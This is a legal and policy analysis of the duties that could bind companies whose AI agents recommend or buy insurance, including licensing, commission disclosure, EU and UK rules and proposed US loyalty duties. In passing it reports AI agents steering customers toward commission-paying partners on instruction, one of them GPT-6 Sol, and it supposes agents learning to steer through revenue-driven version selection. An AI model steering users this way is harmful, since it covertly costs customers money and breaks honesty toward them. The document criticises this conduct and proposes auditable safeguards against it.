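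Hiding commission figures from the ranking program doesn't help if commissions have already affected the information it receives. The provider might have left out insurers that pay no commission, or a comparison tool might have listed the highest payers first. The program that talks to the customer could also ask a question that favours a partner's plan, as GPT-6 Sol did when its instructions told it to. The separation therefore has to begin before the agent collects quotes and continue until the customer has chosen.

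Even if the ranking program has no commission data, the people who run the company will still know how much commission each plan pays. Suppose they try two versions of the program, and the one that gives slightly more weight to how quickly insurers pay claims happens to earn the company 8% more. If they keep the version that earns more and repeat this every month, the agent could gradually learn to steer customers although nobody told it to. To prevent that, the team that chooses between versions would have to judge them by what customers' plans cost and cover, without seeing the revenue figures.

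## What duties could bind the provider of an AI agent?

In most US states, a company that sells car or home insurance through an AI agent can probably rank policies by commission, as long as it has the right licence and doesn't mislead customers about the ranking. The rules are stricter for annuities, for life insurance in New York, and in Europe. Recent proposals would go further by giving providers a legal duty of loyalty to their users.

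### Who needs a licence

US states require a licence from people and companies that sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. NAIC's *Producer Licensing Model Act* (2005), a template for state laws, calls them insurance producers. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *Insurance Conversations with a Robot* takes narrow definitions of the three verbs from Arizona's statute. Selling means exchanging an insurance contract for money on an insurer's behalf. Soliciting means trying to sell insurance, or urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. Negotiating means advising a buyer about the terms of a particular contract, but only if the adviser also sells insurance or obtains it from insurers for buyers.

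Taking an insurer's money doesn't by itself require a licence. The NAIC's *State Licensing Handbook* gives the example of a trade association that gets a fee from an insurer whenever a member buys a policy, but needs no licence because it doesn't sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. A chatbot provider could make the same argument about referral fees, but the strength of that argument would depend largely on what its chatbot tells people.

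Lawyers at Husch Blackwell asked a popular chatbot what car insurance a driver in Austin should get, and it gave general suggestions much like those on a personal finance website. When they asked it to act as the driver's insurance agent and recommend one policy from one company, it accepted the role, named a policy, described the cover, estimated the premium and offered to help with the insurer's quote form. As far as the lawyers knew, the chatbot's provider had no insurance licence.

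They leave open whether this was soliciting. The second answer looks a lot like urging someone to apply to a particular company. But a regulator might hesitate to punish a provider for an answer its chatbot gave only after the user pressed for it, especially if no insurer had paid for it.

Providers can avoid the question of which duties bind them by leaving the sale to a licensed partner. Boleron, a Bulgarian broker that sells through ChatGPT, argues that "AI platforms don't want to become regulated insurance intermediaries themselves" because getting licences in many countries is too much work (Wells, 2026, *Boleron says it is first insurance broker approved by OpenAI*). Boleron benefits if that's true, but OpenAI's use of outside apps is consistent with it. Husch Blackwell's *Deploying AI as a Tool for Your Insurance Business* warns that licensed firms remain liable for what AI recommends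 and can't outsource their duties to it, so the partner can't blame the software for bad advice.

### What licensed sellers owe their customers

A licence doesn't in itself oblige a seller to put the customer's interests first. Under the common law of most states, a broker must take reasonable care to get the cover a customer asks for, or promptly say that it isn't available. The broker usually has no duty to advise whether that cover is enough or to find the cheapest policy.

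New York's highest court recognises a wider duty to advise in a few "special relationships". One can arise when the customer pays separately for advice, relies on the broker's answer to a question about cover, or has depended on the broker's advice for so long that the broker should have noticed this reliance. But in 2011 the court held that brokers had no general common-law duty to tell customers about bonuses they received from insurers.

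Annuities have stronger rules. The 2020 version of the NAIC's model regulation 275, which nearly every state has adopted, requires sellers to act in the customer's best interest without putting their own financial interest first. Sellers must ask about the customer's finances, record why they recommended the annuity, and disclose whether they can offer one insurer's products or several. But the regulation doesn't make sellers fiduciaries, and its definition of a material conflict of interest excludes commission, the payment most likely to cause steering.

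New York's Regulation 187 is stricter and also covers life insurance. Sellers may take commission, but only the customer's interests, not the amount of commission, may influence their recommendation. Brokers' groups challenged the rule as too vague, and the state's highest court upheld it in 2022. If an AI agent sold life insurance under this rule, its provider couldn't instruct it to favour whoever paid commission, as in the flight experiments. Neither rule applies to health, car or home insurance.

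New York also requires most sellers to disclose that the insurer pays them and that the amount may depend on which policy the customer picks. A customer who asks can learn the amount and what the seller would have earned from the other policies it quoted. An AI agent could easily provide that comparison without being asked.

Elsewhere, the rules on disclosing pay are patchy. NCOIL's *Producer Compensation Disclosure Model Amendment to the Producer Licensing Model Act* (2022) is a template that a national council of state legislators first adopted in 2005, soon after the Marsh case. It requires sellers who charge the customer a fee to disclose the insurer's payment and get the customer's agreement before accepting it, but exempts sellers who earn only commission. For individual health policies, a 2020 federal law requires insurers to tell buyers what the broker will earn before they choose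 a plan.

### Deception and the limits of federal power

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices by companies without an insurance licence. Its endorsement guidelines call for disclosure of any connection that might "materially affect the weight or credibility" of a recommendation. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that these guidelines should in theory apply to AI agents. But the FTC cases it cites concern exaggerated claims about what AI products can do, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer".

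A closer precedent for steering is the FTC's case against the comparison site LendEDU, which agreed in 2020 to pay $350,000 after the FTC accused it of selling places in loan rankings that it called objective. An AI provider that falsely claimed to ignore insurers' payments would risk a similar case. The FTC would find it harder to pursue a provider that never claimed to be independent, so providers have a reason to say as little as possible about how they rank policies.

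Federal law also limits the FTC's role in insurance. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, states are the main regulators of the business of insurance, and the FTC Act applies to it only where state law doesn't.

State regulators have so far concentrated on how insurers use AI. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on this in December 2023, and 23 states and Washington, D.C. have since adopted it, according to Bolivar. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* notes that the bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation. The bulletin doesn't address chatbot providers that aren't insurers. The NAIC's *Producer Licensing (D) Task Force Aug. 12, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record a talk about criminals using AI to impersonate licence applicants, but no discussion of whether AI agents need licences.

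New York may be the first to set such duties. Around the start of December, its financial regulator asked companies about the AI agents consumers use, including their risks and the controls on what they can do. It will use the answers to shape future policy, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). The regulator also wants to know who pays when an AI assistant recommends a credit card or bank account, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026).

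### Europe and the UK

The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive, in force since 2018, fits AI agents better than US licensing law does. It defines insurance distribution to include ranking or comparing policies by criteria the customer selects, through a website "or other media", if the customer can directly or indirectly buy a policy that way. A chatbot that ranks policies and then helps the user buy one could easily meet this definition, though one that only gives general information wouldn't.

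Distributors must act in the customer's best interests. They also can't have a pay arrangement that gives them an incentive to recommend one policy when they could offer another that better meets the customer's needs. A literal reading of this second rule would forbid many ordinary differences in commission, but commission is still normal in most of the EU, so regulators evidently don't read it that way.

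An intermediary must disclose whether it earns fees or commission, and any stake of 10% or more that it holds in an insurer or that an insurer holds in it. Mapfre's planned stake in Tuio is well above that threshold. If an intermediary claims to base its advice on a fair and personal analysis, it must look at enough of the market to justify the claim.

The EU's AI Act has much less to do with steering. It classes AI as high-risk if it assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance, but this category doesn't cover an agent that compares finished policies. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act also bans manipulative and deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, but paying €150 too much for car insurance probably doesn't count as significant harm.

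In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court considered when an intermediary that earns commission owes its customer loyalty. In the three cases before it, car dealers had arranged loans for buyers and taken commission from the lenders. The court held that the dealers weren't fiduciaries, because they were plainly trying to sell cars at a profit and had never undertaken to put the buyer's interests ahead of their own. The commission therefore couldn't count as a bribe.

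One buyer, Marcus Johnson, still won under consumer credit law. The lender had paid the dealer £1,651, or 55% of the total cost of his credit. The paperwork also gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, when it had promised this lender first refusal.

Johnson's argument wouldn't help someone who simply buys an insurance policy, because the law he relied on covers only credit. But AI providers may be more exposed than car dealers if they advertise an agent that works only for its user, because that sounds like the promise the dealers never made. English law also normally treats an insurance broker as the customer's agent, and FCA rules require firms that sell insurance to act in the customer's best interests.

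### Three AI services under US law

Licensed comparison companies such as Insurify offer apps inside chatbots. Nsure's app shows home insurance quotes from several insurers in ChatGPT and then sends the customer to Nsure's website to buy, according to Coverager's *Nsure launches ChatGPT app for home insurance quotes*. A company that sells policies this way needs a licence. ChatGPT's provider probably doesn't need one if ChatGPT only opens the app and displays its quotes, but this is less clear if ChatGPT adds its own text urging the user to choose one of them.

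The app's owner has to take reasonable care and follow any disclosure rules, but it generally has no duty to rank car or home insurance policies by how well they serve the customer. In most states, the owner could probably show only quotes from the insurers that pay it most, like the comparison tool in an earlier example, as long as it told customers that it showed only selected partners.

A general chatbot that carries insurance ads has even fewer duties. An ad in a separate box is much like a newspaper ad, and the NAIC's model act exempts general advertising that doesn't solicit. The chatbot's own answers could count as soliciting if they push one insurer's policy, especially if that insurer is paying. OpenAI has promised that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If that promise were false, the FTC could treat it as deception, but only if someone discovered it.

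Some services fall between an ad and a broker. InsurConnect's ChatGPT app helps people in Texas find a licensed human agent, and Coverager's *InsurConnect comes to ChatGPT* reports that agencies can pay InsurConnect for referrals and better placement. InsurConnect says it isn't an agency and doesn't quote or sell insurance. It may therefore owe customers very little when it chooses an agent for them, even though the human agent owes them certain duties.

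Suppose an agent charges its user $10 a month, takes nothing from insurers, and both chooses and buys the policy. This is becoming technically possible. For example, Recamara reports that ChatGPT can get quotes from Kin's website through WebMCP, a way for sites to offer their functions to AI agents. The agent advises a buyer about a particular contract and then obtains it, which is close to the legal definition of negotiating. Its provider would probably need a licence, even though the agent doesn't act for an insurer and so isn't selling in the legal sense.

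Charging a monthly fee can bring further obligations. The New Mexico Register (2018) has a separate category, the insurance consultant, for anyone who gives professional advice about a policy for a fee. In New York, charging for advice can help create a special relationship, which carries a duty to advise. A service that charges its users may therefore face the most rules even though it has the weakest conflict of interest, while a chatbot funded by insurers' advertising may need no licence.

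If insurers insisted on paying this agent a commission, its provider might want to refund the money to the user. Many states restrict these refunds, called rebates, which makes it harder for a provider to compete by removing its conflict of interest. Refusing the commission might not help the user either, because the insurer could charge the same premium and keep the commission.

### A duty of loyalty in federal law

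Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop or deploy AI agents, starting in regulated areas such as health care and finance. They argue that agency law, which requires human agents to be loyal to the people they act for, doesn't already impose this duty. The law treats software as a tool of the person using it, so the software can't be a legal agent. The company behind it probably isn't the user's agent either, because agency requires the user to control what the agent does.

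The second reason is less convincing for a company that undertakes to buy someone's insurance. Human brokers use a lot of their own judgment, yet courts treat them as agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that such a company plays a similar role, but expect that imposing the duty would take a statute or regulation.

Their duty has four parts. Companies would have to:

- disclose referral fees, revenue-sharing deals and other commercial ties that could influence the agent
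- make sure the agent doesn't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the user's interests
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's explicit agreement before certain high-stakes actions

The last of these would be useful in insurance because mistakes are hard to undo. An agent that cancelled a 68-year-old's Medigap policy to save her money might leave her unable to buy another. The limit on data would stop a provider from telling insurers the highest premium a customer said she could afford.

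However, the proposal applies only when the agent acts with authority the user has delegated to it. It might not cover a chatbot that recommends a plan but leaves the user to fill in the application, even though the recommendation causes most of the harm. For insurance, the duty would need to begin when the agent gives personal advice.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill with similar duties, S. 5051. He published a draft in June 2026 and announced the bill on 21 July in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reviewed it.

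The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would require large online platforms to give users' chosen AI agents the same access that users have. In return, the agents' providers would register with the FTC. An agent couldn't benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause foreseeable harm or go against the user's reasonable expectations. It would have to act with ordinary care, keep records that the user could see, and not use the user's data for advertising. Users couldn't waive these duties by accepting terms of service. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a provider whose agent steered a million people could face a very large fine.

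The draft would fit insurance badly. It covers only agents that deal with large online platforms, meaning services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. An agent that got all its quotes from smaller insurers' websites might have no duties under the draft, and those insurers could still block it. The FTC would write the rules with three banking and consumer finance regulators, but no insurance regulator. As worded, the ban on self-dealing covers benefits to the software agent, but commission goes to the provider. Lawmakers could fix that by adding a few words.

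Baker and Dellaert's *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry* (2018) argues that automated advisers should be honest and competent and recommend suitable products, but that regulators can't assume they meet these standards, because people with their own incentives design the software. Regulators would need to understand how the program matches customers to products, where its data comes from, and how it presents the options. That would take staff with skills that insurance departments have rarely needed.

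They think the effort would be worthwhile because one program may advise as many people as thousands of brokers do, so a regulator who finds a flaw in it can correct the advice for everyone at once. The same scale makes an undiscovered flaw more dangerous, since every customer gets the same bad advice and no rival broker is giving different advice.

### Duties that someone could check

"Act in the user's best interest" is too vague to test. For insurance, a duty of loyalty could include the four requirements in this table.

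| Requirement | What the provider would do | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| State the panel | List the insurers it searched, and any that blocked it or gave no price | Compare the list with the state's register of insurers |
| Keep pay out of the ranking | Hide payments from the ranking program and from staff who choose between versions of it | Run paired tests and inspect what the program received |
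| Show rejected options | Show the policies that are cheapest on average and in a bad year, plus the current one, and say why it passed them over | Recalculate the costs and compare the reasons with the customer's answers |
| Keep records | Save the answers, quotes, instructions, software version and expected pay behind each recommendation | Rerun a sample of old recommendations |

Of the two health plans in the first section, the high-premium plan costs $440 more on average and pays the agent's provider $90 more, but costs $2,200 less in a bad year. If an agent recommended it, the customer would see both plans and the reason for the choice, which is that she has $1,500 in savings and couldn't pay an $8,000 medical bill.

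An auditor could rerun the case with $50,000 in savings. If the agent still recommended the high-premium plan but gave a new reason, the auditor would have grounds to look further, perhaps by equalising the commissions.

The options should include the customer's current policy, because a provider paid by commission earns more when people switch. The other three requirements depend on record keeping. Customers often discover a problem only when they make a claim, so the provider should keep the records for as long as someone could still sue over the advice.

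### Objections to a duty of loyalty

Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) is the best-known attack on similar ideas. It responds to the law professor Jack Balkin's proposal that companies such as Facebook should owe loyalty to the people whose data they hold. Khan and Pozen argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when the company exploits its users. A doctor can make a living by treating patients well, but a company that sells targeted advertising makes money from the conduct that a duty of loyalty should prevent. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would make such companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from their market power and business models.

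A provider's duties to shareholders don't rule out a duty to users. Directors have to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, and Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that health care and financial companies already manage duties to patients and clients alongside those to shareholders. The objection about business models is harder to answer. A subscription agent could meet the requirements in the table without much trouble, but a provider whose income depends on which insurer the user chooses would be constantly tempted to steer that choice. The duty would therefore work better alongside limits on how insurers can pay providers.

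According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the duties in Warner's bill could push providers away from behavioural advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees.

A duty can govern how the provider reaches a recommendation even when nobody can define the best policy. That is often the case, because people differ in how they feel about risk, service and particular doctors. The provider would choose a reasonable method in advance, apply it regardless of who pays, and explain the result. It could also follow a few firm rules, such as never recommending a dominated plan unless the customer has a cash problem that justifies it. These requirements wouldn't catch a provider that picked its quality measures to favor the insurers that pay it most, unless staff also had to record why they chose those measures.

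Free tools might disappear if the duty cost too much. Suppose, using invented figures, that a free AI agent has a million users, 5% of them buy a policy through it each year, and the average commission is $150. The provider earns $7.5 million a year, so it could spend $1 million on audits and records and stay free. A rival with 50,000 users would earn only $375,000, so the same costs would force it to close or start charging.

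Regulators could reduce that problem by supplying standard test customers and asking less of small providers. Warner's draft would let independent bodies certify agents, which might be cheaper than each provider defending its own methods. It wouldn't recognise a certifier that got most of its revenue from one provider. A duty of loyalty doesn't require a ban on commission. An agent could stay free to use and take commission as long as the payments didn't affect how it ranked policies, though its provider would probably earn less than one that steered customers.

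### Who pays when several companies are involved

A single recommendation may involve the developer of the model, the owner of an app and an insurer. Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty on both the developer and the company that deploys the agent, but only for agents under their control. Control seems the right test for steering. The owner of a comparison app should be liable if the app drops the cheapest quote before it reaches the chatbot, and the chatbot's provider should be liable if it takes money to open one app instead of another. A developer that only sells access to its model, and can't see the instructions another company has written, has a good argument that it should owe no duty unless it trained the model to favour someone.

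Under Warner's draft bill, an agent could hand its authority to another company's AI only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would then have the same duties. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss if the agent misunderstands an instruction or a malicious website tricks it.

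In insurance, a provider's loyalty to the customer can reduce her protection. The New Mexico rule treats a seller appointed by an insurer as the insurer's agent in any dispute between the insurer and the customer. Suppose a customer tells such a seller's app that she smokes, and the app leaves this off the application. She can argue that the insurer knew, because its own agent did. If an independent AI agent working only for her makes the same mistake, the insurer can treat the mistake as hers and may refuse to pay a claim. A loyal provider would therefore need enough liability insurance to cover its agent's mistakes.
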